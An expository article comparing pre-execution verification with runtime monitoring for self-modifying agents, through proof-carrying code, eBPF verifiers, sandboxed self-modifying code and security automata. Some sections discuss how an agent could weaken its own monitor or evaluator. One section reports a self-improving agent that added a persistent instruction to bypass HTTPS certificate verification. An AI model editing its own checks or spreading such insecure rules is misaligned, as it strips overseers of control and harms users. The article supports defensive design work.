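# Checking a plan before execution versus monitoring it at runtime in self-modifying reasoning systems

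## Plans, rules and systems that rewrite them

A self-modifying reasoning system is a program that works out what to do and can also change the plans, rules, tools and sometimes the code it works from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, calls an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update stored material and so change its later behaviour. One of the survey's examples is a personal assistant that keeps its user's corrections.

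The operators of a self-modifying system usually want some requirement to hold the whole time it runs. A precise statement of that requirement is called a specification, and two families of methods aim to keep the system within it. A pre-execution check accepts or rejects a plan, program or self-change before it runs. A monitor checks the system's actions as they occur and reports or stops violations. Each method's guarantee depends on certain things staying the same, and a self-modifying system may change them.

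One example is an assistant with access to a user's files and mail. It draws up a plan for each request and may rewrite its planning rules. Its only specification is that no Send may follow a FileRead. This specification comes from *Enforceable Security Policies*, where Schneider (2000) had in mind downloaded programs that might read private files and leak their contents. It is crude, because reading one file bars the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the run, even if the file held nothing private. But it makes a good example because anyone can easily tell whether a given run breaks it.

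Leslie Lamport separated safety from liveness in 1977, in work on programs with several processes. George Necula published proof-carrying code in 1997, and Schneider's analysis of monitors followed in 2000. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider that approach impractical in real settings. Their own system is one of a newer group that judge rewrites by test scores instead of proofs.

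### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of observable actions that a running system produces. One morning's trace for the assistant might be Send, Send, FileRead, Search, which satisfies the specification. Adding another Send at the end would violate the specification, and no later action could undo the violation.

Because the damage cannot be repaired, the specification is a safety property. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Alpern and Schneider (1985) define this formally in *Defining Liveness*. A property P is a set of infinite traces, where a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. Let σᵢ be the first i steps of a trace σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. For the assistant, i is the position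 of the first Send that follows a FileRead.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every request eventually gets a reply." Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P, so no finite trace can refute it. A user who has waited a week for a reply still cannot prove that it will never come. With a deadline added, "every request gets a reply within twenty steps" is a safety property, because it is violated once twenty steps pass without a reply.

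Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Considering only the safety property would be a mistake for the assistant, because an assistant that never does anything satisfies "no Send after FileRead". In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Lampson (1990) gives the example of a traffic light that stays red in all directions, which meets its safety specification until drivers lose patience and start to ignore it.

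The two requirements can also conflict. Suppose the assistant reads a file while a request is outstanding. Replying would be a Send, which is now forbidden, so no continuation satisfies both requirements. A mechanism that blocks the Send preserves the safety property but leaves the user waiting forever. Avoiding this requires checking the order of the steps before the first one runs.

### What a check sees and what a monitor sees

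Say the user wants a meeting with Ann on Tuesday. The assistant plans to read the calendar file, then message Ann to propose another day if there is a clash, or enter the meeting if there is none.

A pre-execution check examines the text of this plan without running it. It follows both branches, finds a FileRead followed by a Send in one of them, and rejects the plan before the assistant has opened any file. The verdict covers every run the plan could produce. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report on runtime verification, similarly contrasts model checking, which exhaustively explores a model of the system and considers all possible executions, with runtime verification, which checks a single execution.

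A monitor observes only the current run, up to the present step. For this specification it needs to store just one bit, "file read", once the assistant has read the calendar. If there is a clash, the monitor stops the Send; otherwise the run ends normally and the user has a meeting. Schneider notes that such a monitor lacks the information to predict later steps or alternative runs, whereas compilers and theorem provers analyse a static text and can deduce facts about all runs. He uses this limit to prove that monitors can enforce only safety properties.

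In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor can return one of three verdicts: true, false or undecided. Using only the trace, a monitor for the assistant's specification can return "false" or "undecided" but never "true", because any clean trace might still continue with a FileRead and then a Send. It can return "true" only when given further information about the system, for instance that the mail account closes for good at noon.

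The check is not simply the stronger method, since it has just rejected a plan that would run harmlessly on any day without a clash. It also examines only a model of the assistant and its surroundings, and Bollig points out that a model may contain runs that never occur in reality, so the verdict can mislead. The opposite error is worse, because if the model leaves out one way of sending messages, the check will let through a plan that uses it.

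A check before execution also requires a written plan or program to examine. If the assistant chooses each action only after it has the result of the previous one, there is no finished plan, so the check must examine the planner itself, which is a much larger program. A runtime monitor still works in this case because it doesn't require a model of the system.

### Finding a proof and checking one

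A plan with two branches is easy to check by hand, but one with a loop may have infinitely many runs, and a check can cover them all only by proof. Alpern and Schneider remark that safety proofs rely on an invariance argument, which shows that a statement is true at the start and that every step preserves it.

Suppose the assistant plans to send a reminder to everyone on an address list and then read the week's files. The invariant is "as long as the sending loop runs, the assistant has read no file". It holds when the loop starts, and each pass preserves it because the loop body contains no FileRead. Every Send in the plan is inside the loop, so the assistant never sends anything after reading a file, however long the list is.

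Finding the invariant is easy in this example, but it can take ingenuity in a long program with many interacting parts. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an inference rule, a step that the reasoner counts as valid. A proof checker tests each line in turn. If ten rule applications are possible at every step, a search for a fifty-step proof has 10⁵⁰ sequences to choose from, while the checker reads only one.

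Kurt Gödel asked how wide this gap is in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which the blog Computational Complexity reprinted in *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006). His question was how many steps the best possible machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to n, or even to n², he wrote, a machine could take over the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves the lower bound Gödel asserted in the letter, which is that the number of steps grows at least as fast as n.

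That bound is weak because just reading a proof of n symbols takes about n steps, so the result does not show that finding a proof is harder than checking one. Whether search can always be fast is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Designers rely on the gap they meet in practice, where no known search method is quick on every problem and a checker can be a small program.

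Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, a system can use separate parts for the two tasks. The part that finds proofs can be large, complex, unreliable and constantly changing, because a faulty proof fails the check and wastes only time. Only the checker has to be right about what counts as a proof. Proof-carrying code relies on this division. A program arrives with a proof, which the host checks before running the program.

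### The trusted base

Lampson calls a component trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification, whether or not it is reliable. These components and everything they depend on make up the trusted computing base, or trusted base. Lampson wants as few trusted components as possible, each as simple as possible, because a failure in any of them can break the system's guarantee. His example is an elevator with a brake whose only job is to stop the car if it exceeds a fixed speed. The software that schedules the cars may be complicated and full of errors, but the brake does not depend on it.

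For the monitored assistant, the trusted base contains the monitor's code, its one bit of memory, the mechanism that intercepts actions before they reach the file system and the mail server, and the operating system and hardware. Schneider states two conditions: the assistant must be unable to write to the monitor's state, and the definition of Send must cover every way of sending a message, including low-level ones.

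A pre-execution check instead depends on the proof checker, the formal statement of the specification, the description of what each tool does, and the mechanism that ensures the plan that runs is the one that passed. Lampson would add people to both lists, such as the administrators who decide who may do what.

The planner appears on neither list, so the assistant can rewrite it any number of times without affecting the guarantee. Under Lampson's rule about dependence, a designer loses this advantage if the assistant can write to the file that holds the monitor's code. The monitor then depends on the planner not to change that file, so the planner becomes part of the trusted base, along with every successor (every version of the system that exists after a rewrite).

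### What a self-modifying system may change

"Self-modification" covers changes that affect a guarantee in very different ways. The table lists six of them, along with a seventh case, a change in the world, which the assistant does not make but which can invalidate a check just as thoroughly.

| What changes | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|
| The current plan | It moves "read the calendar" ahead of "write to Ann". |
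| The rules or policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation) | It adopts the rule "look in the project folder before answering anything". |
| The inference control (which valid steps it tries, in what order and for how long) | It tries short plans first and gives up after ten seconds. |
| The set of available actions | It installs a calendar tool whose invitations carry free text to other people. |
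| The checker or monitor | It edits the monitor so that opening a cached copy no longer counts as FileRead. |
| The specification | It replaces the old line with "no Send to outsiders after FileRead". |
| The world (not a self-modification) | An administrator sets a shared folder to mail every saved document to the team. |

The later sections ask of every mechanism which of these changes it tolerates.

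The rule about the project folder looks diligent, but it turns every later reply into a Send after a FileRead. Approvals of earlier plans don't cover the plans this rule will produce, so a check has to examine either each new plan or the rule itself. The monitor doesn't need to change, because the actions it watches are the same as before. The monitor fails with the calendar tool, because an invitation can carry a file's contents outside the organization without a Send appearing in the trace. The administrator's folder setting has the same effect, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

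Inference control and inference rules are easy to confuse, but a new rule can make an invalid proof valid, while a change to control cannot. A new search order, for example, changes only control, so it may lead the assistant to a proof sooner or make it miss one. If only the planner uses a new rule, adding it is a change of rules like any other. If the proof checker uses it too, adding it also changes the checker.

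Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide self-modification differently, into algorithmic, representational, architectural, substrate and metacognitive changes. They study which changes leave a system able to learn from limited data. Their metacognitive part both puts the candidate edits in order and approves them. Guarantees require separating these two jobs, because ordering is part of inference control, while approval is done by a gate, the point that every action or self-change must pass.

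A rule change may not be labelled as one. Chen and colleagues describe how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then authority to use a tool, as an agent stores and reuses it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system, in which one component rewrites both itself and the component that performs tasks. Benchmark tasks with self-signed certificates led this component to add a standing instruction to bypass HTTPS certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

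Changes to the specification pose another problem because the user sometimes wants them. "No Send to outsiders" may well be the better rule. Pu and colleagues call for authorisation of any revision to behavioural requirements, which means checking who may write the new line rather than what it contains. They also warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the criteria measure.

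Recent systems differ in which parts they leave editable. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes its own rules in plain language but cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the record of accepted changes. The design assumes the agent is not trying to get round these controls and offers no defence if it does. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) leaves several prompts and a model of the environment editable. The tools, the evaluator, the compiled enforcement of the gate and all permission and security constraints are fixed. But the editable prompts include the gate's initialisation prompt, so the gate appears to be partly editable.

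Hyperagents allows the most self-modification of the three. The system can edit its tools, its control flow and the procedure that generates its later edits. The evaluator, the task data and the underlying language model stay fixed. In the main experiments, the method for choosing which version to build on next is also fixed. Zhang and colleagues observe that every implemented system has some fixed parts, if only its hardware, execution environment and objective. In future work, they want to make the evaluation protocols and eventually the hardware editable too, which would let a successor rewrite the evaluator.

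## Proof-carrying code and programs that change their own instructions

Applications sometimes need to run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, which can read and write all of the machine's memory. A network monitor, for example, may install a filter that selects the incoming packets it needs. Such a program may be unsafe. The kernel can check every memory access as the program runs, which slows it down, or verify in advance that all of them are safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, took the second approach and left the hard part, producing a formal proof that the code meets the kernel's specification, to the application. The application delivers the proof with its machine code, and the kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

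### From machine code to a condition

The kernel's designer publishes the specification, which Necula and Lee call a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the kernel guarantees about registers and memory when it calls the code), the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program is safe.

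Necula and Lee define safety in terms of memory access. They write rd(a) when a program may read the word at address a, and wr(a) when it may also write there. They describe an imaginary processor that works like the real one, a DEC Alpha, except that it tests rd(a) before every load and wr(a) before every store, and gets stuck if a test fails. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on the imaginary processor. Once someone has proved that no test can fail, the real processor can run the program without the tests.

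Suppose the kernel keeps a record of two eight-byte words, puts the address of the first in register r0, and lets an application read both. A program that reads the second word needs three instructions. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction and computes what must be true just before each one runs.

| Instruction | Effect | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | puts r0 + 8 in register r1 | rd(r0 + 8) |
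| LDQ r2, 0(r1) | loads the word at address r1 into r2 | rd(r1) |
| RET | returns to the kernel | nothing |

The load requires rd(r1). The addition sets r1 to r0 + 8, so the procedure replaces r1 with r0 + 8 in that requirement. The formula to prove is that the precondition implies rd(r0 + 8) for all contents of registers and memory. The precondition grants both rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8), so the proof only has to extract the second.

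Necula and Lee's own version of this example restricts writes further. The first word is a tag, and a program may change the second word only if the tag is not zero. A program that writes without testing the tag produces the requirement wr(r0 + 8), which does not follow from the precondition. If the program tests the tag and skips the write when the tag is zero, the requirement becomes "if the tag is not zero, then wr(r0 + 8)", which is exactly what the precondition states. The program still tests the tag each time it runs, but the kernel adds no test of its own.

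The inference rules have to match the hardware. Necula and Lee's program reaches the tag by adding 8 to r0 and then subtracting 8. In ordinary arithmetic this always gives back r0, but registers hold 64 bits and sums wrap around. Their rule therefore treats the result as equal to r0 only if r0 fits in a register, and the precondition has to state that it does.

The application has to find the proof. When the kernel receives the package, it computes the formula itself from the enclosed code and checks whether the enclosed proof proves that formula. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation in which a proof is valid if it passes a type check, similar to the one a compiler uses to ensure that a program never adds a number to a name. Their proof checker took about five pages of C.

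### Altering the code or the proof

Because the kernel computes the formula itself, an attacker gains little by changing the package in transit. Suppose the attacker changes the 8 in the first instruction to 16, so that the program reads beyond the record. The formula now requires rd(r0 + 16), but the enclosed proof concludes rd(r0 + 8), so the check fails. Rewriting the proof as well doesn't help, because the precondition allows no access at r0 + 16 and so no valid proof exists.

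The kernel accepts some other changes. If the attacker uses register r3 in place of r1 throughout, the formula stays the same, so the old proof still fits, and the program still reads only what it is allowed to. If the attacker changes the 8 to 0, the program would still be safe, since it reads the first word, but the formula changes and the old proof no longer matches it. The kernel rejects the package, and the sender needs a new proof.

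Every program the kernel accepts therefore comes with a valid proof about the exact code the kernel will run. By Necula and Lee's safety theorem, such a program never gets stuck on the imaginary processor if it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition.

Proof-carrying code protects the kernel, but only against violations of the published specification. An attacker could replace a filter that selects web traffic with one that selects nothing and attach a valid proof, because the specification doesn't cover which packets a filter should select. The application would need a digital signature to detect the swap. However, Necula and Lee point out that signatures establish where a program came from, not whether it is safe, and an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one.

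### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters that they wrote by hand in assembly language. The simplest has 8 instructions and accepts all Internet Protocol packets. The longest has 47 instructions and accepts two kinds of packets exchanged between two given networks. A filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forward, so it always terminates.

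Each package of code and proof took up 385 to 1,024 bytes, and the proofs were about three times as large as the code. Checking a package took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds on a 175 MHz workstation. The theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no help, but sometimes a programmer had to supply a fact of arithmetic before it could finish.

The speed comparison used equivalent filters on 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. It compared the proved filters with the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets filters and checks each access; software fault isolation, which inserts checking instructions into the machine code; and the safe part of the language Modula-3, whose compiler adds bounds checks where it can't rule out an error. The proved filters were the fastest per packet, about ten times faster than BPF filters and about 25% faster than those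 with inserted checks.

The factor of ten overstates how much runtime checking slows a filter, because BPF also spends time interpreting each instruction. Software fault isolation is the fairer comparison, since Necula and Lee inserted its checks into the same hand-written code. But those checks enforced a looser specification than the proofs did, because they let a filter read the whole 2,048-byte block containing the packet, including whatever came after the packet.

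Checking a packet filter's proof takes time at the start, which the filter makes up by processing each packet faster than filters made safe by other methods. Necula and Lee found that a filter that selects packets by destination port made up the time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. Their network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these would take only about half a minute.

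None of the four filters contains a loop, but Necula and Lee also proved that a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop was safe. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand and include it in the package, and they considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program that has many conditionals in a row, although this didn't happen in their examples. When a proof is too hard to find, the producer can add a runtime check to the code and prove the easier statement that remains.

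### Supplied proofs in Linux

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through eBPF, an extended form of the Berkeley Packet Filter. A verifier inside the kernel examines every program first. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), this verifier both searches for an argument that the program is safe and checks that argument, under strict time and memory limits. It rejects even a safe program if it can't reconstruct an invariant. Doing all this also makes the verifier hard to implement correctly. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) pointed to severe bugs in the verifier that could let malicious programs through.

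The patch series *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, November 2025) proposes letting the verifier use proofs found outside the kernel. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it works out what would have to be true for the program to be safe and sends this condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a solver with more than 500,000 lines of code looks for a proof. The kernel does not rely on any of that code being correct, because it checks the proof with about 5,000 lines of its own.

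Sun's running example takes an unknown 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, which leaves 0 or −1. A bitwise "and" with −134 turns this into 0 or −134. The program then reaches a faulty instruction only if the result equals −136, which can't happen. The existing verifier tracks only rough bounds on the value, which include −136, so it rejects the program. With the patch, the solver returns a 715-step proof that the branch is unreachable, the kernel checks the proof, and the program loads.

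Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed with the patch. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check, a thousand times longer than Necula and Lee's filters took. The 512 aren't a random sample of eBPF programs. Sun told the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov that they were what remained of 1,588 compiled files, many of them variants of the same source, after removing those the verifier analysed in the same way.

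Sun's design keeps the old verifier and supplements it where verification is difficult. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their source code, and a special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, where a small checker uses them. Fink's prototype is closer to the 1996 design. A generator outside the kernel supplies the loop invariants and proof steps, and the kernel's checker confirms each step without any search of its own. The prototype so far handles only a subset of eBPF programs. Fink considers the specification a central difficulty because it must cover every kernel function a program may call and must change whenever those functions do.

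The kernel functions that verified programs call are also a gap in the guarantee. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers keep adding functions that let these programs do what the verifier would forbid. Even if a program's own instructions are flawless, a function it calls can cause damage.

Fink lists another open question, which arises because the eBPF checkers examine bytecode that a compiler in the kernel may later translate into machine code. A mistake in the translation can make an approved program unsafe, so the compiler is part of the trusted base. Necula and Lee didn't face this question because they proved statements about the machine code that the processor runs.

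### Code that changes after the check

The 1996 paper models a processor that holds the program as a fixed list of instructions, separate from the memory that a store can change. Real machine code is itself held in memory as bytes, so a store may be able to change it. Suppose the three-instruction program passes the check, and something then changes the 8 in its first instruction to 16. The proof is still valid for the original program, but it does not cover the changed one.

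The packet-filter specification lets a filter write only to its scratch area, so a proof of memory safety also proves that the filter never changes its own code. A self-modifying program can't meet such a specification. Its designer can still forbid changes to the machine code and store everything that can change elsewhere, recheck each piece of code that changes, or prove in advance that every change the program can make is safe.

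#### Memory that is writable or executable

The usual way to forbid changes to a program's instructions is to let each region of memory be writable or executable, but never both at once. *code loading and security* (2016) recommends this separation because it makes bugs harder to exploit. An attacker who tricks a program into storing harmful bytes can't get the processor to run them from there. The article also names two legitimate tools that conflict with this rule. A debugger sets a breakpoint by writing one byte into the program's instructions, and a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while it runs, has to write code and then execute it.

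Such a compiler can write the code first and then have the operating system make the region executable. According to slides from a compiler course at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the operating system then has to change its page tables and typically make the other processor cores discard their cached copies of them. On many processors it also has to clear the instruction cache, or a core may go on running the old code.

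Write protection can also detect attempts to change code. Bruening (2004) describes a system that runs programs from a cached copy of their code and has to detect changes to the original. It protects the original's pages, so any attempt to write there interrupts the program. This fails if the writing instruction is on the same page as its target, because the program then can't make progress. In these cases the system compares each code fragment with a saved copy before running it, which adds a lot of overhead.

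A strict ban on rewriting can slow a program down far more. V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, writes the positions of object fields into its machine code and updates them as the objects change. *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues, 2011) reports that V8 ran about twelve times slower in tests with this technique switched off.

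The separation also covers only what the processor executes directly. The planning rules of the assistant from the previous section are text that the planner reads as data, so the assistant can rewrite them without writing to an executable page. Separating the two kinds of memory keeps the machine code of the planner, checker and monitor intact, but the assistant's plans still need their own check.

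#### Checking each new fragment

Ansel and colleagues wanted web pages to be able to include their own language engines, including V8, without the browser having to trust them. They extended Native Client, a sandbox that uses software fault isolation to confine machine code to its own region of memory. Native Client checks code once, when it loads, so it couldn't run programs that write new code. With the extension, the engine can't write to executable memory and must call the runtime, a small trusted program, to add, change or delete code.

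To add code, the engine prepares it in ordinary data memory and calls the runtime. The runtime first copies the code to private memory so that no other engine thread can alter it between the check and the installation. It then verifies that every risky memory access or jump has a guard, a few instructions that force the address into the permitted region. While the runtime copies the approved code into place, each 32-byte block begins with a halt instruction, so a thread that reaches the block too early stops instead of running half-written code.

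The rules for changing existing code are stricter. The new instructions must pass the same verification, occupy the same bytes, and begin and end where the old ones did. These boundaries matter because instructions on these processors vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one would make the processor read a different instruction from the one the runtime checked. The engine also may not add, remove or alter a guard. It can still change a constant or redirect a jump, which is most of what V8 needs.

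As with a loop invariant, the code satisfies the constraints when it first loads and every permitted change preserves them, so they hold after any number of changes. No one has to supply a proof, because the constraints are simple enough for the runtime to verify by inspection. Their simplicity also limits the guarantee. They confine the engine to its memory and a list of approved calls, but they don't ensure that it computes correct results, and they cannot enforce a specification such as "no Send after FileRead".

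V8 ran 28% slower in the sandbox on 32-bit processors and 51% slower on 64-bit ones. Mono, an engine for the language C#, ran 2% and 21% slower. Little of this slowdown came from rechecking code. Ansel and colleagues switched off the sandbox's features one by one and estimated that validating code changes slowed V8 by about 2% and 5%. The guards and the padding between instructions slowed it much more, because the processor has to execute them every time the code runs.

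Current eBPF research also rechecks programs after rewriting them. The eBPF Foundation describes a project called ePass, which transforms programs inside the kernel, for instance to add safety checks. The verifier rechecks every transformed program before it runs and checks inserted instructions like any others, so errors in the transforming code do not endanger the verifier's guarantee.

#### Proving all the rewrites in advance

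A proof can also cover a program that rewrites its own instructions. Suppose the three-instruction program overwrites the constant in its first instruction with 0 or 8, depending on which word it needs to read. The proof must now describe the constant as part of memory, with the invariant "the constant is 0 or 8". The requirement rd(r0 + 8) becomes rd(r0 + c) for every c allowed by the invariant, and the precondition permits both reads. The proof must also show that the program never writes any other value there or changes its remaining instructions.

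In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg presented a general method for verifying programs that change their own instructions. According to *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), they treat program code like any other data structure in memory and reason about it with separation logic, in which a proof about one part of memory stays valid whatever happens in the rest. The 2019 paper criticises the method for requiring a person to write the invariants, and considers it and two related approaches too abstract for practical use.

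Researchers have since used the idea in ordinary work on machine code. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) treats a program as bytes in memory that the program may overwrite as it runs. Its basic statement has three parts, P, Q and F. From every starting state in P, the program eventually reaches a state in Q, and F limits what may differ between the two states. If F doesn't allow the code's own bytes to change, proving the statement also proves that the code is the same at the end as at the start.

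Some of the work can be automated. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser that extracts memory-safety properties without hand-written invariants, and reports running it on several of Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's examples. The analyser has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Still, the programs remain small. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) offers machine-checked proofs about real code that changes parts of its own instructions. It demonstrates them in detail on a toy program, but gives only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs software while it runs.

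A fixed program can simulate any self-modifying one by treating the changing instructions as data, so in theory self-modifying code should not need special methods. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, accept this argument but point out that it leaves out timing, concurrency and the internal state of the processor. For example, if the instruction cache still holds the old bytes, the processor runs code that is no longer in memory, which a proof about the contents of memory does not cover. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, therefore included a model of the cache when proving a just-in-time compiler correct.

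Myreen's result also covers more than my-constant-is-0-or-8 proofs can, since nobody has to list the possible rewrites.

The proof is about the compiler, and it holds for every piece of machine code the compiler can produce, including code it generates on demand during a run. The compiler stays fixed. If a system could also rewrite its own compiler, the proof would have to deal with how a successor reasons, which a later section covers.

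### How long the code must stay unchanged

Proofs and rechecks cost time at every change, whereas runtime checks cost time at every event. Let C be the time for one proof check and s the time saved per event by running without runtime checks. After n events the saving is n × s, so the proof pays for itself once n is greater than C/s. As an illustration with round numbers, take a check of 2 milliseconds and a saving of 0.5 microseconds per event:

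n > 0.002 s / 0.0000005 s = 4,000

If the code changes more often than once every 4,000 events, runtime checks take less time overall. Necula and Lee's measurements fit the formula. Their port filter took 1.71 milliseconds to check. It made up that time after 1,200 packets when compared with BPF, which implies a saving of about 1.4 microseconds per packet, and after 28,000 packets when compared with software fault isolation, which implies a saving of only 0.06 microseconds per packet. When runtime checks are faster, the code has to stay unchanged for longer before checking it in advance saves time.

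The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the proof. In 1996 that task fell to the application, but a self-modifying system often has to find its proofs on the same machine that checks them. If finding one takes 5 seconds, as it did for the quicker packet filters, the threshold in the illustration rises from 4,000 events to about 10 million.

Ansel and colleagues ran into the same trade-off when they moved a newer version of V8 into their sandbox. This version rewrote its code more often, and one benchmark ran about 22 times slower inside the sandbox than outside. They then made two small changes, one of which was to have V8 wait longer before specialising a function, so that it rewrote code less often. The slowdown on that benchmark fell to 31%.

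The calculation hardly matters for a slow system. An assistant that takes one action per second needs more than an hour for 4,000 actions, and in that time it saves only the 2 milliseconds that the check took. The reason to check its plans in advance is that a monitor may intervene too late, as in the calendar example.

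## Runtime monitors and the limits of both methods

A monitor needs a rule for deciding, before each action, whether to allow it, but it does not need a proof or a finished plan. Schneider writes such rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each allowed combination of current state and action. If the table has no entry for the current state and the next action, the monitor stops the program before the action takes place.

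### The automaton for "no Send after FileRead"

This specification needs only two states.

| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no file read (start) | go to "file read" | stay | stay |
| file read | stay | no entry | stay |

Suppose the assistant answers a message from Bob and then turns to the Tuesday meeting with Ann. If the calendar shows no clash, the trace is Send, FileRead, AddMeeting. The automaton stays in "no file read" for the Send, moves to "file read" when the assistant opens the calendar, and stays there while the assistant adds the meeting. Every action has an entry, so the run ends normally.

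If there is a clash, the assistant looks for a free day and tries to write to Ann, so it attempts Send, FileRead, Search, Send. The first three actions take the automaton to the state "file read". The table has no entry for Send in that state, so the monitor stops the assistant before it sends the message to Ann. The actual trace is Send, FileRead, Search, which satisfies the specification.

A monitor can run beside the program or inside it. Schneider describes two prototypes, built with Úlfar Erlingsson, that insert the automaton into a program's code before the program runs. The inserted code keeps the current state in variables that the rest of the program can't access. Schneider also points out that a monitor can ignore any action that would leave the state unchanged. The assistant's monitor can therefore ignore everything except the first FileRead and any Send after it.

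### Why stopping a program enforces only safety properties

Schneider's theorem is about monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping it. Π is the set of all traces the program can produce, and p is the test that the monitor applies to a single trace. In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". As before, σᵢ is the first i steps of σ, and τσ is the finite trace τ followed by σ.

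| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The program meets the specification exactly when each of its traces passes the test on its own. | Π meets the specification ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Π: p(σ) |
| Once a finite trace fails, every continuation of it fails too. | ¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ) |
| A trace that fails does so after finitely many steps. | ¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σᵢ) |

The first condition holds because a monitor sees only the current run. The second holds because a program may end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow an unacceptable trace on the assumption that later steps will repair it. The third holds because the monitor must intervene at a definite point.

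Suppose a trace σ violates the specification. Some beginning σᵢ then fails by the third condition, and every continuation of σᵢ fails by the second. The specification therefore meets Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

The requirement "every request eventually gets a reply" can't meet all three conditions. If p rejects finite traces with an outstanding request, the second condition fails, because a reply may still come. If p accepts them, the third fails, because a trace in which a request is never answered has no finite prefix that p rejects.

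The policy "Messages to outsiders reveal nothing about private files" breaks the first condition. Whether the message "Tuesday doesn't suit me" reveals something depends on what the assistant would have written if the calendar had been empty, and that is a different trace. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter safety property instead. "No Send after FileRead" is one such property, so it also blocks harmless messages.

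The theorem also implies that monitors can be combined. If the user adds a second monitor that allows at most ten messages an hour, the two together enforce both specifications, and each can be written independently of the other.

### Actions that a monitor sees but can't stop

Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. If every request must get a reply within twenty seconds, the deadline still passes without a reply if the monitor stops the assistant. Schneider used a similar example to show that his condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the limit is twenty steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the assistant before the twentieth step, although the user still gets no reply.

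Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into an exact condition. They distinguish actions the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of their specifications forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by counting ticks and refusing logins. Another requires a delivery within three time units of each request, which no monitor can enforce because it can't prevent the tick that completes the violation.

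Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a specification exactly when three conditions hold. First, every trace that violates the specification must have a prefix that no continuation can make acceptable, and that prefix must not end in an action the monitor can only observe. Second, an algorithm must be able to decide which finite traces can still turn out acceptable. Third, the empty trace must satisfy the specification, since the monitor can't intervene before anything has happened.

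It matters little whether the assistant's monitor can prevent a FileRead. If the user opens a file and its contents appear in the assistant's working memory, the monitor only has to detect this and then block every Send. But if the monitor detects messages only from the mail server's log, after they have gone out, it can't prevent a Send. The trace FileRead is still acceptable, but FileRead, Send violates the specification, so the monitor would have to enforce something stricter, such as "no FileRead at all".

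Basin and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in advance whether a specification written as a finite automaton is enforceable, though in the worst case it needs a great deal of computation. They also prove that no such algorithm exists for specifications written as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory. A rule such as "after a failure, undo every step in reverse order" needs that stack.

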